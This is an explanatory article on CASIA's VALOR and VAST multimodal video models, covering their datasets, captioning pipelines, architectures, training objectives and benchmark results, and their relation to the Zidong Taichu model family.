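# VALOR and VAST: video, audio and language models from Liu Jing's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences

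## The group, Zidong Taichu and what the models are asked to do

VALOR and VAST are artificial-intelligence models that connect video with written text. Both process a clip's images and soundtrack, and VAST also processes its subtitles, which transcribe the speech. The models can find a clip that matches a sentence, describe a clip in a sentence, or answer a question about what happens in it. Liu Jing's research group at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), in Beijing, published VALOR in April 2023 and VAST a month later.

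Most video models of the time learned from picture and text alone. *VALOR* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap with a clip whose frames show only the inside of a room, while a siren reveals a police car outside. The caption ends "with the sound of a police car in the background". A model that receives only the frames may describe the room well, but it has no evidence of the police car, so it could not be expected to return this clip in a search for police cars.

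Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *VAST*, extend the argument to speech. Much of the content of conversations, news reports and instructional videos is in what people say, and they argue that VALOR concentrates on environmental sounds at the expense of speech. VAST therefore receives the transcript as a separate input. Researchers call each kind of input a *modality*. The four modalities here are vision (the frames), audio (the soundtrack), subtitles (the transcribed speech) and text. The group calls handling all four in one model *omni-modality*.

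### Three tasks and their scores

In *text-to-video retrieval*, the model gets a sentence and a pool of clips, and ranks the clips by how well they fit the sentence. In a benchmark, a fixed test set for comparing models, each sentence has a designated correct clip. The usual score is Recall@1, or R@1, the percentage of sentences for which the model ranks the correct clip first. If a benchmark has 1,000 sentences and 1,000 clips, and the model ranks the correct clip first for 500 sentences, its R@1 is 50. Blind guessing would score 0.1. Guessing correctly gets harder as the pool grows, so the same R@1 on two benchmarks does not mean the same thing. The score can also be unfair, because a clip that fits the sentence as well as the designated one still counts as a miss.

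In *captioning* the model gets a clip and writes a description. A clip can be described well in many ways, so benchmarks supply one or more human captions and measure how closely the model's wording resembles theirs. The usual measure is CIDEr, which breaks each caption into runs of one, two, three and four words and gives each run a weight. The weight rises with the number of times the run occurs in the caption and falls with the number of clips in the benchmark whose human captions also contain it, so "police siren" counts for more than "there is a". CIDEr takes the cosine similarity between the model caption's list of weights and each human caption's list (1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they share nothing), then averages over the human captions and the four run lengths. The standard software multiplies the result by 10, and papers usually multiply it by a further 100, which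 is why scores can exceed 100. Liu and colleagues cite 149.8 for GIT2, a large image-and-text model from Microsoft, on a well-known image benchmark. CIDEr measures shared wording and doesn't directly test whether a caption is true, so "an emergency vehicle passing by" would score low against a human caption that mentioned a police car.

*Question answering* is simpler to score. The model gets a clip and a question, such as "What is making the noise outside?", and gives a short answer. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that match the official ones.

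Each of these tasks changes with the modalities the model is given. Liu and colleagues list nine variants: retrieval, captioning and question answering, each with vision alone, audio alone or both. In the example of the room with the siren, a caption from vision alone can leave out the police car and still be right, but an audiovisual caption that leaves it out is incomplete. Chen and colleagues add two combinations for VAST: vision with subtitles, and vision with audio and subtitles.

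### Basic terms

To compare a sentence with a film clip, a computer needs both in a common form. VALOR and VAST convert them with *encoders*, networks that each turn one modality into lists of numbers, or *features*. Both models have separate encoders for vision, audio and text, and VAST also uses its text encoder for subtitles. The features from different encoders are unrelated at first, and training has to align them.

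*Contrastive learning* does this by comparing right and wrong pairs. Four clips and their four captions, for example, make sixteen possible pairs, of which four are right and twelve are wrong. Training adjusts the encoders so that the features of the right pairs become more alike and those of the wrong pairs less alike, and repeats this over millions of clips in much larger batches. Retrieval then takes little computation, because the system encodes the whole archive once and stores the features. For each new query, it only has to encode the query and run a quick similarity calculation for each stored clip.

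A single summary of a clip is too coarse for writing a caption, though, so the models use *cross-attention* for that task. This mechanism compares each word's features with those of the frames and of successive stretches of sound. It converts the comparisons into weights, uses them to mix the frame and sound features, and adds the mixture to the word's own features. The word "chair" can therefore draw mostly on the frames, and "siren" mostly on the soundtrack. Searching an archive this way would be slow, because the model would have to process the query afresh with every clip.

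*Pretraining* is the long, general stage of training on a large corpus. *Fine-tuning* is a shorter, later stage that uses the training set of one benchmark. A *zero-shot* result comes from a model that has not been fine-tuned on the benchmark it is tested on. The distinction matters when comparing scores because fine-tuning teaches a model the benchmark's conventions, such as the typical length of its captions, as well as the task.

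### Liu Jing's group and its papers

Liu Jing and Chen Sihan contributed equally to VALOR, and Chen is also the first author of VAST. Liu is the corresponding author of both papers. VALOR lists both at the School of Artificial Intelligence of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and at the National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition, which is part of CASIA. Their VALOR co-authors are from the same laboratory, except Tang Jinhui of Nanjing University of Science and Technology. All seven VAST authors list CASIA as an affiliation.

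VALOR appeared as a preprint in April 2023, and the journal *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* published it in October 2024. VAST appeared as a preprint in May 2023 and at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, the same year. Each paper introduced a model and a training dataset. VALOR-1M contains about a million clips captioned by paid human annotators, and VAST-27M contains 27 million clips captioned by other AI models.

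### OPT, the model of 2021

Two years earlier, the group had already built OPT (Omni-Perception Pre-Trainer), a model for text, images and audio, which it presented in a preprint dated 1 July 2021. It is unrelated to the OPT language model that Meta released in 2022. The group's model has three encoders that process one modality each, and a fourth, the cross-modal encoder, that combines their outputs and models the relations among them. Two decoders, networks that generate an output from features, then produce text and images. OPT's successors, VALOR and VAST, generate only text.

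OPT's pretraining works at three levels. At the token level, the model fills in hidden tokens, the small units into which it divides its input. At the modality level, it reconstructs a whole text or image. At the sample level, it determines whether an image, a text and a recording belong together. The training procedure also hides each entire modality with a probability of 0.3, so that OPT trains on incomplete input. If the modalities are hidden independently, OPT receives all three in about a third of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

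The group trained OPT on a modest scale, using four V100s, Nvidia graphics processors that dated from 2017, and 641,716 triplets, each made up of an image, a caption and a speech recording. The recordings set OPT apart from what came later because they contain people describing the picture aloud, with no sound from the scene itself. A model could not learn from such data that a siren means a police car. OPT could learn how spoken words relate to written words and to pictures, which is useful for speech recognition or for making an image from a spoken request, but that is a different skill from recognizing what is happening in a video from its sound.

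The group left two problems open. The first was that triplets of image, caption and matching audio are scarce, although captioned images are plentiful. The second was how to train on examples that lack a modality. Hiding a modality at random does not solve this, because the procedure needs a complete triplet to start with. In its 2023 work, the group addressed the scarcity with new datasets. It addressed the missing modalities with a technique it calls *modality grouping*, which trains the model on several combinations of modalities so that it still works when one is absent.

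### Zidong Taichu

Zidong Taichu (紫东太初) is CASIA's family of multimodal foundation models, which are large, broadly trained models that developers adapt to many uses. Xu Bo, the institute's director, launched it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 9 July 2021, eight days after the OPT preprint. According to Science and Technology Daily's *图片、文字、语音都能理解 这个AI平台是“全能”选手* (2021), a virtual character named Xiaochu composed a poem for the audience, recognised a rocket launch in a video and described an astronaut at work on a robotic arm. Xu singled out the system's ability to make sound from images and images from sound. He also said that it could train on loosely matched data from all three modalities or any two of them, which lowers the cost of collecting data. The OPT preprint had just listed a very similar problem as unsolved. The newspaper describes no experiment behind Xu's claim,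 so it is hard to tell whether the Taichu team had a better method or a looser standard for calling the problem solved.

CASIA describes this first version as a model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *多模态大模型的实践与思考* (Zhu 2024), a set of slides by the CASIA researcher Zhu Yousong, gives the same figure. It also lists 900 million loosely linked items of image, audio and text data, a domestic computing centre of 200 petaflops and more than 50 functions. Some accounts in English are less precise. For example, *From Perception to Cognition*, a May 2023 news item on the site of MindSpore, Huawei's AI software framework, gives "hundreds of billions of parameters". The difference probably comes from translation, because the Chinese 千亿 means 100 billion but writers also use it for the general order of magnitude.

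Given these figures, it is unsafe to assume that OPT and Taichu 1.0 are the same model. Taichu's 900 million items are about 1,400 times as many as OPT's triplets, and four V100s are too few to train a 100-billion-parameter model. Taichu also runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. MindSpore reported in the same item that a model of intermediate size, with 3.8 billion parameters, was now open to outside developers. It handles images, text and speech and was also built for Ascend. Results for OPT, the 2021 research model, are not evidence about either of the larger models.

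Some accounts call OPT the technical core of Taichu. No known statement from CASIA or Huawei confirms this, but the circumstantial evidence is good. Zhu describes Taichu 1.0 as learning through tasks at the level of tokens, modalities and samples, the same three levels that OPT uses. Wang Jinqiao, whose team launched Taichu, also co-wrote the OPT paper. The paper probably describes, on a small scale, an approach that Taichu 1.0 shared. It is unknown how much of OPT's design was kept in the larger model.

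Version 2.0 followed in 2023. Wang Jinqiao described it at a Huawei developer event on 6 May, and Xu Bo formally announced it on 16 June, the date given in a notice by the Chinese intellectual-property firm Kangxin, *中国科学院自動化研究所、フルモーダル大規模モデルを発表* (2023). It added video, sensor signals and 3D point clouds (sets of points that map the surfaces of objects) to the earlier text, images and audio. In MindSpore's *Zidong Taichu 2.0*, Xu explained the additions by pointing to factories, which produce readings of temperature, humidity and pressure, and hospitals, which produce structured test results alongside scans.

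Version 3.0 came out in Wuhan on 26 November 2024. China Daily's *'Zidong Taichu' multimodal model 3.0 launched at OVC* (2024) credits CASIA and the Wuhan Artificial Intelligence Research Institute with developing it and mentions advances in algorithms, data processing and training, but gives no technical detail.

By 2026 Taichu was an organisation as well as a model. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Researcher on Multimodal Model* (2026) describes three parts: a research centre at CASIA for theory, Wuhan AI Research for engineering, and a company for products. Wang heads the Wuhan institute and chairs the company. The team is now interested in AI for science and embodied AI, which controls robots and other physical machines. On 15 September 2026 the company released ZDTaichu5.0-9B, an open model with about 9 billion parameters, meant for spatial perception and for planning physical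 tasks. Yicai's *紫东太初开源ZDTaichu5.0‑9B* (2026), citing the company, reports that it came first among models under 10 billion parameters on eight of nine benchmarks of spatial understanding.

### Does Taichu contain VALOR or VAST?

There is no known public statement, in Chinese or English, that Taichu 2.0 or any later version contains VALOR or VAST. Zhu mentions neither model in his slides, though he covers Taichu 2.0 in some detail and discusses other CASIA models by name. MindSpore's account of the launch does not mention VALOR or VAST either.

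There are still connections between Taichu and the group behind VALOR and VAST, and the best documented are through people. OPT shares four authors with VALOR (Liu Jing, Zhu Xinxin, Guo Longteng and Wang Weining) and four with VAST (Liu Jing, Zhu Xinxin, Zhao Zijia and Sun Mingzhen). Wang Jinqiao is also an author of OPT, which closely links Taichu's leadership to the group. However, OPT dates from 2021, and Wang Jinqiao is not an author of either 2023 paper.

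VALOR and Taichu 2.0 are also described in similar terms. One of VALOR's two training tasks is "Multimodal Grouping Alignment", which aligns text with vision, with audio and with the two combined. Zhu describes Taichu 2.0 as a framework of 全模态分组对齐, "omni-modal grouping alignment", followed by fusion and decoding, and MindSpore reports progress in "multimodal grouping" encoding and decoding. The phrase is unusual enough that coincidence seems unlikely, and the timing fits, because VALOR came out two months before the formal launch of Taichu 2.0. An idea from VALOR quite plausibly went into Taichu 2.0. But colleagues at one institute can share an idea, or just a name for it, without sharing code or trained parameters, and Taichu 2.0 handles 3D data and sensor signals, for which VALOR and VAST have no encoders.

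The newest model, ZDTaichu5.0-9B, does not appear to be built on VALOR or VAST. In *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区*, published in China Science Daily, Zhao (2026) reports that it uses Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B as its language component and Nvidia's C-RADIOv4-H as its vision component. Zhao lists text, images and video as inputs, but not audio.

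## How the captions were made for VALOR-1M and VAST-27M

To train VALOR, the group needed clips with captions that describe both sights and sounds, but in early 2023 no large public corpus had them. The largest video corpora took their text from speech-recognition software. HowTo100M pairs 136 million clips from instructional YouTube videos with transcripts of the narration, and HD_VILA_100M does the same for about 100 million clips on varied subjects. Transcripts are easy to produce, but they record what people say, which often differs from what the camera shows. Liu and colleagues give an example from HD_VILA_100M in which two people exchange holiday recommendations, and the transcript doesn't mention the trees, wooden sign and blue sky in the picture. Speakers may also name something visible before or after the clip that shows it. Like OPT's recordings of spoken descriptions, transcripts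 can help a model learn about speech but not about other sounds, such as sirens.

WebVid-2.5M uses alt-texts, the short descriptions that websites attach to pictures and videos. These match what is on screen better, but they rarely mention sound, and the WebVid clips have no soundtrack. Small collections such as AudioCaps (about 51,000 clips) and Clotho (about 5,000) already had captions for sounds, but those captions don't describe the visuals.

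### VALOR-1M and VALOR-32K

The group took its clips from AudioSet, a collection that Google built for sound recognition. It has over two million 10-second excerpts from YouTube videos, with labels from 527 sound classes. The group downloaded the clips that were still online and threw out the broken ones. Liu and colleagues usually give the total as a million clips, though the total in their statistics is 1.18 million.

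The CASIA IVA Group, named on VALOR's project page, says a professional labelling company wrote the captions. The group first trained 500 annotators online, telling them to cover the main subjects, activities, scene, objects and sounds, and showing them sample captions. It also gave them a table of each clip's AudioSet labels and encouraged them to check it before writing. The labels help annotators identify difficult sounds, but they also make AudioSet's mistakes more likely to carry over into the captions.

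The annotators began with the roughly 32,000 clips of VALOR-32K. The group checked these captions itself and told the annotators which faults were common and which clips had them, and the annotators rewrote the unsatisfactory captions. For VALOR-1M, three annotators checked each caption, and it had to be rewritten if at least two of them objected. All of this took about two months. If all 500 people worked every day, each wrote about 40 captions and made 120 checks a day, which is fast for an unfamiliar task.

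The VALOR-32K benchmark has 25,000 clips for training, 3,500 for validation (choosing settings) and 3,500 for testing. It tests retrieval and captioning, both with captions that cover picture and sound, whereas earlier audiovisual benchmarks tested only question answering. The VALOR-32K clips come from the parts of AudioSet in which every sound class has a similar number of examples. VALOR-1M comes from the much larger remainder, where some sounds are far more common than others.

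### How much of a caption is about sound

Liu and colleagues measure this with what they call *audio concept density*. They start from the 632 categories in AudioSet's full classification of sounds and split those that list several similar sounds, which gives 759 concepts. Software then removes capitals and punctuation from every caption and looks for each concept. The density is a simple fraction, with both totals taken over the whole dataset:

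audio concept density = number of audio concepts found ÷ number of words

One VALOR-32K caption reads "In the ranch, a man holds a horse and speaks." "Horse" is an AudioSet category, and if the software looks for exact matches, it is the only match in ten words, so the density is 10%. A weakness of the measure is that it counts the horse, which isn't described as making any sound, but misses the man's speech, the only sound mentioned, because the AudioSet categories use the words "speech" and "man speaking" rather than "speaks".

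VALOR-1M scores 9.7%, against 3.3% for WebVid-2.5M, 3.4% for HowTo100M and 1.1% for HD_VILA_100M. Some of the difference must come from words like "horse", because MSVD, a benchmark of silent clips with human captions, scores 6.7%. AudioCaps, whose annotators described only sound, scores 17.3%. The measure is rough, but a score about three times WebVid's is good evidence that the VALOR annotators wrote about what they heard.

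### VAST-27M

VALOR-1M's annotators did not write down what people in the clips said. Chen and colleagues argue that adding this by hand for many more clips would have cost too much. Liu and colleagues had already planned to enlarge VALOR-1M by generating and filtering captions automatically. For VAST-27M, the group instead generated captions for a different and much larger set of clips.

The clips come from HD_VILA_100M. The group dropped clips shorter than 5 seconds or longer than 30, and those without a picture, a soundtrack or subtitles. It kept only 27 million of the remaining clips to limit downloading, storage and computation. These are spread evenly over the corpus's 3.3 million source videos, at about eight clips per video.

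Next the group trained two captioners, one for pictures and one for sound. They trained the vision captioner first on web images, including 100 million image-text pairs drawn at random from LAION-400M, then fine-tuned it on human captions from four datasets: MSCOCO, VATEX, MSRVTT and MSVD. All four are also benchmarks, which matters when judging VAST's scores. They trained the audio captioner on VALOR-1M and on WavCaps, a set of 403,000 recordings whose web descriptions ChatGPT had filtered and rewritten. They didn't fine-tune it, because the human-captioned audio sets are so small that the model might have overfitted to a narrow range of sounds.

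Each captioner wrote five captions per clip, drawing each word at random from the ten most likely candidates so that the captions differed. A language model, Vicuna-13b, then received three of the vision captions, three of the audio captions and the subtitle. Vicuna is an open model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA on conversations that users had shared. The group didn't train it further for this task. They prompted it to summarise the repetitive captions in one sentence, giving picture, sound and speech equal weight, rather than string the inputs together. Each clip has 11 captions (five vision, five audio and one merged), which makes 297 million captions for the 27 million clips. The merged captions average 32.4 words, about twice the length of those in VALOR-1M.

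One of the clips that Chen and colleagues print comes from a cooking video, and it went through these steps as follows:

1. The vision captioner produced three different accounts. In one, a woman pours a liquid into a large glass bowl. In the second, someone puts yellow cheese in a bowl, and in the third the substance is butter.
2. The audio captioner described a woman "introducing and showing her ingredients", a woman introducing her favourite foods, and a person cooking.
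3. The subtitle recorded the speaker's remark that condensed milk is easy to buy and that she was putting it in a big bowl.
4. Vicuna wrote that a woman introduces and shows her ingredients, including condensed milk, which is readily available in the market, and puts it in a big bowl.

The subtitle made clear what was in the bowl, so the combined caption left out the cheese and butter mentioned in the vision captions. Those errors remain in the dataset, however, because the vision captions are also used for training. The audio captions have a different fault. They describe things that can't be heard, such as a woman showing her ingredients. This is probably because VALOR-1M's captions describe picture and sound together, so an audio captioner trained on them learns to guess at the picture.

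Merging can add errors too. In a clip of a surfing contest, the commentator describes an "explosive closeout", surfers' term for a wave that breaks all at once. Vicuna turned this into a close-up of the surfer in one of its captions. Another merged caption, for a clip of a man driving, includes a wish for unlimited fuel and a drive into the sunset, presumably taken from what he said. The group had criticised transcripts for recording opinions in place of events, but some of those opinions remain in the merged captions.

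### Tests of the data

Chen and colleagues tested whether generated captions train a better model than the clips' original subtitles. They pretrained models on different corpora for the same number of steps, then fine-tuned them on MSRVTT, a benchmark of 10,000 varied clips. The models received only the frames. R@1 on MSRVTT was 40.3 with the subtitles as captions and 49.1 with the generated vision captions. The clips were the same, so the 8.8-point difference comes from the text, although the vision captioner's own training on MSRVTT captions may have contributed. The merged captions gave 47.5, slightly less than the vision captions, probably because they mention sounds and speech that a model with only frames can't match to anything.

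The gain was smaller for sound. For retrieving recordings from Clotho v2, the generated audio captions gave an R@1 of 23.1, against 21.0 for VALOR-1M and 22.0 for WavCaps. On AudioCaps they only tied with VALOR-1M, at 47.4. Having more than twenty times as many clips didn't improve the result there, which is less surprising given that much of the audio captioner's training came from VALOR-1M.

Another test used frames, sound and subtitles together. It included YouCook2, a benchmark of narrated cooking videos, and a version of VAST-27M with the captions and subtitles joined end to end. The table gives R@1 for retrieval.

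| Pretraining data | MSRVTT | YouCook2 | VALOR-32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these corpora | 37.6 | 32.6 | 37.8 |
| VALOR-1M | 45.4 | 29.3 | 70.8 |
| VAST-27M, captions joined | 44.4 | 36.9 | 49.9 |
| VAST-27M, captions merged by Vicuna | 53.0 | 44.0 | 58.8 |

Using Vicuna to merge the captions added 7 to 9 points on each benchmark. The gain in captioning varied more, with the CIDEr score rising from 159.0 to 187.5 on YouCook2 but only from 71.4 to 71.7 on MSRVTT.

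Pretraining on VALOR-1M still gave clearly better results on VALOR-32K. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the two datasets sharing a video source and a caption style, which is plausible because the same annotators wrote both sets of captions to the same instructions. Subtitles may also play a part, because every VAST-27M clip has them and most VALOR-32K clips don't. On YouCook2, where the narration carries much of the content, pretraining on VALOR-1M gave worse results than no such pretraining. Human captions are therefore poor pretraining data for a benchmark that depends on something the annotators left out.

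In the VALOR paper, Liu and colleagues compared retrieval on MSRVTT after pretraining on different datasets. The score was 39.5 with VALOR-1M, against 35.7 with WebVid-2.5M, 36.3 with CC3M (a collection of captioned web images) and 30.4 with a 10-million-clip sample of HD_VILA_100M. They attribute the higher score to the quality of VALOR-1M's captions. But only the VALOR-1M model had audio during pretraining, while all four had it during fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better captions from that of the added audio.

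The frames-only test in the VAST paper helps separate the effect of sound from that of caption quality. In that test, VALOR-1M scored 42.8, barely ahead of WebVid-2.5M at 42.4 and behind a larger collection of captioned images at 45.2. The models and training lengths differ between the papers, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that much of VALOR-1M's lead came from sound. That would still be an advantage of the dataset, since WebVid and CC3M have no sound, but it is little evidence that VALOR-1M's captions describe pictures any better.

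### Human and generated captions

Neither paper reports how much its captioning cost. At the pace of VALOR-1M, the same 500 people would have needed nearly four years to write one caption for each VAST-27M clip, and longer if they also had to include the speech. In *LongVALE*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the high cost of manual labelling a major barrier to work on video with picture, sound and speech, and they automate the annotation.

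Automatic captioning also takes a lot of computation. Chen (2026) reports in *Action100M*, which describes a later dataset of human actions from another team, that dividing the videos and captioning the segments took about 1.3 million hours on V100 processors. Using a language model to combine the results took another 0.3 million hours on newer chips. This produced 147 million annotations, at an average of about 39 seconds of processor time each. Raw video is easier to obtain. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, has since collected around 80 million videos totaling about 13.5 million hours. The clips in VAST-27M total at most 225,000 hours, since each is 30 seconds or less.

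Human captions contain mistakes too. In one VALOR-32K caption a cat is "barking from time to time", but AudioSet's tags for the clip list two meows. Some of the English is odd, perhaps because annotators translated from Chinese. Different annotators make different mistakes, so many of these should average out in training. But a captioning model that mistakes condensed milk for cheese will probably do so in every similar clip, so adding clips only repeats the mistake. The VALOR-1M captions went through three checkers. For VAST-27M, Chen and colleagues describe rules for choosing clips but no comparable check on the finished captions.

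The VAST paper acknowledges that VAST-27M and the VAST model may carry over biases from the language model and from the data behind the captioners. The vision captioner learned from web images, and the audio captioner learned from descriptions rewritten by ChatGPT and captions written by the VALOR annotators. Vicuna then added any biases it had picked up from LLaMA and from users' conversations. Generated captions made a corpus of this size possible, but both captioners still depended on human-written ones.

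### Release and reuse

The group released VALOR-32K for download first and said VALOR-1M would come later. For VAST, Chen and colleagues said early on that they would release the code, model and dataset once the paper was accepted. There is no known count of the VALOR-1M or VAST-27M clips still online, but losses from video datasets can be large. After downloading and filtering AudioSet, which had more than two million clips, the group was left with about 1.2 million usable ones.

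VALOR-32K is less exposed to this problem because its video files are available directly. Riahi, Radman and colleagues (2025) link to them in *Valor32k-AVQA v2.0*, which presents a dataset of 225,487 questions and answers about 28,863 of the benchmark's videos. The dataset covers nearly all of the 3,500 test clips but only 2,942 of the 3,500 validation clips. Deleted videos would probably have affected both parts about equally, so the gaps more likely arose when the questions were made. The dataset is licensed only for research use. The terms for the three original datasets are less clear, and a licence for captions would not cover the videos, whose rights normally stay with the people who made them.

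GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the questions from frames of each clip, AudioSet's sound tags and the original human caption. People checked a sample of the results. About 58% of the questions need only the picture, 20% only the sound, and 22% both. For the clip of the barking cat, GPT-4o followed the tags rather than the caption and wrote a question about how many times the cat meows.

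## How the models are built and trained, and what they share with Zidong Taichu's design

The group built VALOR mostly from networks that other teams had already trained. Each part can therefore already process its own modality to some extent, and the new training mainly has to connect the parts.

### VALOR's parts

The text encoder is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It splits a sentence into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,522 words and word fragments, then produces features for each token that depend on the rest of the sentence.

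The vision encoder in the smaller of the two VALOR models is Video Swin Transformer, which compares nearby frames with one another. The larger model processes each frame separately, using CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images and texts from the web.

Both model sizes process sound with the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST), which was pretrained to recognise sounds on AudioSet, the collection that also supplied VALOR's clips. Software cuts the soundtrack into five-second stretches and measures the energy in 64 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. This produces a spectrogram for each stretch, a grid of 64 by 512 values. AST processes patches of the spectrogram much as a vision encoder processes patches of an image.

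The last part is the decoder, which generates text. It is also a BERT, with a cross-attention layer added to each block so that it can use information from the frames and sounds. The decoder shares all its other weights with the text encoder, which makes the model smaller. In a test by Liu and colleagues, sharing weights had little effect on performance, raising R@1 on VALOR-32K from 53.8 to 54.7 and lowering the CIDEr score from 50.3 to 50.0.

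The smaller VALOR model has 342 million parameters and trained for 200,000 steps on 6.5 million examples. The larger has 593 million parameters and trained for 500,000 steps on 33.5 million examples. The group used eight Nvidia A100 processors and, to save computation, gave the model only one frame and one stretch of sound per clip during pretraining. VALOR could therefore learn very little about movement until fine-tuning, when it received more frames.

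The group tried replacing BERT with CLIP's text encoder, which is already aligned with CLIP's vision encoder, but decided to keep BERT. With VALOR-1M as the only pretraining data, the switch to CLIP's encoder raised R@1 on MSRVTT from 47.7 to 50.6 but lowered it on VALOR-32K from 64.3 to 59.3. Liu and colleagues suspect that when the text and vision encoders are already aligned, the model can reduce its training error without using the audio, and so learns less from it.

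### Aligning text with pictures and sound

VALOR has two training tasks. The first, Multimodal Grouping Alignment, is a form of contrastive learning. For each caption in a batch, the model calculates a similarity score with every clip, and the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

loss for caption i = −log [ exp(s(Tᵢ, Xᵢ)/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(s(Tᵢ, Xⱼ)/τ) ]

Here Tᵢ is the caption, Xᵢ is its matching clip, and the sum runs over all the clips in the batch. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The fraction is the matching clip's share of the total, so the loss approaches zero as that share approaches 1. The model also compares each clip with every caption, and the two directions have equal weight.

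Many contrastive models reduce the sentence to one list of numbers and the clip to another. VALOR instead compares every token with every frame and every stretch of sound:

s(T, X) = ½ Σₘ wₘ maxₙ(tₘ · xₙ) + ½ Σₙ uₙ maxₘ(tₘ · xₙ)

The first half takes each token's best match in the clip, and the second takes each frame's or sound's best match in the sentence. The weights w and u each add up to 1. The model learns these weights, so "siren" can count for more than "the".

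An invented example shows the calculation. Suppose the caption has only two words, "dog" and "siren", and the clip has one frame and one sound, with these similarities and equal weights:

| | Frame | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "siren" | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The best match for "dog" is the frame (0.8) and the best match for "siren" is the sound (0.7), so the words average 0.75. Matching the frame and the sound to the words gives the same pairs and the same average, so the score is 0.75. Without the sound, the best match for "siren" is the frame (0.1), and the words average 0.45. The frame's best match is still "dog" (0.8), so the score is (0.45 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.625.

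The loss depends on how this score compares with those of other clips. A second clip might show the same dog but have no siren, and its sound might have a similarity of 0.1 to both words. From the frames alone, both clips score 0.625, so the scores don't separate them. With sound, the first clip scores 0.75 and the second 0.45. At a temperature of 0.1, also an invented figure, adding sound raises the right clip's share in the formula from 0.5 to about 0.95 and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.05.

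The finer comparison helped only a little. It raised R@1 on MSRVTT from 34.9 with whole-sentence matching to 36.7, while R@1 on VALOR-32K stayed at 54.9. The learned weights added 0.1 points on MSRVTT and 0.5 on VALOR-32K.

### Learning to write captions

In the second task, Multimodal Grouping Captioning, the model fills in missing words. The training procedure hides 60% of a caption's tokens, and the decoder has to predict them from the frames, the sound or both:

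loss = −log P(hidden token | earlier tokens, clip features)

To predict a hidden token, the decoder can use only the tokens to its left. This matches how it later writes a caption, one token at a time from the beginning. For question answering, it can use the whole question, and training hides only the answer.

Liu and colleagues tested five ways of giving the decoder both pictures and sound. One of the simplest worked best. It joins the two lists of features end to end and lets one cross-attention layer attend to the combined list. This method scored 59.0 CIDEr on MSRVTT, against 57.4 for the best alternatives, which used separate layers for pictures and sound.

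The total loss is the captioning loss plus 1.5 times the alignment loss. Training one model on both tasks slightly improved captioning but lowered R@1 on VALOR-32K from 55.6, the score with alignment alone, to 54.9.

### Why VALOR trains on three groups

Both tasks have "grouping" in their names because VALOR performs each one with three groups of modalities (text and vision, text and audio, and text with both) and averages the three losses. Since VALOR-1M always has picture and sound, it would be simpler to train only on the full combination. To see how that would affect performance, the researchers pretrained models on different groups, using the alignment task alone. The table gives zero-shot R@1 on VALOR-32K when the model searches by vision, by audio or by both.

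| Groups in pretraining | Vision | Audio | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text–vision | 38.3 | 0.0 | 38.3 |
| Text–audio | 0.0 | 17.1 | 14.5 |
| Text–both | 34.9 | 10.2 | 50.5 |
| All three | 37.1 | 16.9 | 50.7 |
| All three, plus three more | 34.5 | 16.9 | 48.2 |

The model trained only on text and vision scores 0.0 on audio, which is what guessing among 3,500 clips would give. Its audio encoder could already recognise sounds, but no training had connected its features with words. Fine-tuning raises the score only to 7.2, compared with 17.0 for the model pretrained on all three groups.

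A model trained only on text paired with vision and audio together scores 10.2 on audio alone. It has learned to use sound mainly as a supplement to the picture, and it does worse when the picture is missing. A model trained on all three groups (text with vision, with audio, and with both) comes within about a point of the specialised models on vision and on audio, and scores slightly higher on the combination than the model trained only on that.

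The three extra groups match vision with audio, audio with text and vision together, and vision with text and audio together. They improved the searches they were meant for. R@1 for matching vision and audio directly, for example, rose from 5.6 to 11.7. But most scores on the main tasks fell, so the team kept only the original three groups. The model that scored 5.6 had never trained on matching pictures with sounds. It probably learned to do so indirectly, by aligning both with the same captions.

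Grouping matters less for captioning. After fine-tuning on Clotho, a model pretrained on all three groups scored 40.4 CIDEr and one pretrained only on the full combination scored 38.1. On VALOR-32K, the first scored 49.8 and the second 50.0.

### What VAST changes

VAST's fourth modality, subtitles, needs no new network because it goes through the text encoder, which is still BERT. VAST uses EVA-CLIP, an improved version of CLIP, for vision and Microsoft's BEATs for audio, both newer and larger than VALOR's encoders. The full model has 1.3 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the larger VALOR. Chen and colleagues trained it on 64 Nvidia V100s for about 205,000 steps. Slightly more than half of those steps used still images with captions, and only 60,000 used VAST-27M, the one corpus with subtitles.

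Of VAST's three training tasks, captioning works as in VALOR, again with 60% of the tokens hidden. The contrastive task is simpler than VALOR's. The model joins one summary each of the frames, the sound and the subtitles, converts the result into a single list of numbers, and compares it with another for the caption. This makes searching fast but loses VALOR's word-by-word comparison.

A new matching task brings back some of that detail. The text encoder processes the caption a second time, with its cross-attention layers switched on, so that each word can draw on the frames, sounds and subtitles. A small network then estimates the probability p that the caption belongs to the clip. The training examples include wrong pairs that are hard to tell from right ones. The standard loss for such a yes-or-no decision is

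loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

where y is 1 for a right pair and 0 for a wrong one, and training averages the result over all pairs. Chen and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, in the NeurIPS version as well as the preprint. This must be a misprint. For a right pair, the printed formula gives −0.11 when p is 0.9 and −2.30 when p is 0.1. Since training reduces the loss, it would teach the model to give the wrong answer. With the minus sign, the values are 0.11 and 2.30, and the correct answer has the lower loss.

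VAST searches by first ranking all the clips with the fast contrastive comparison, then using the matching network to reorder the top 50. In a pool of 1,000 clips, this means 50 runs of the slower network per query instead of 1,000. A clip ranked 51st or lower in the first stage can't move into the top 50. Liu and colleagues had considered VALOR's lack of a matching step an advantage because it made the model faster. VAST gives up some of that speed, and Chen and colleagues don't report how much accuracy the reordering adds.

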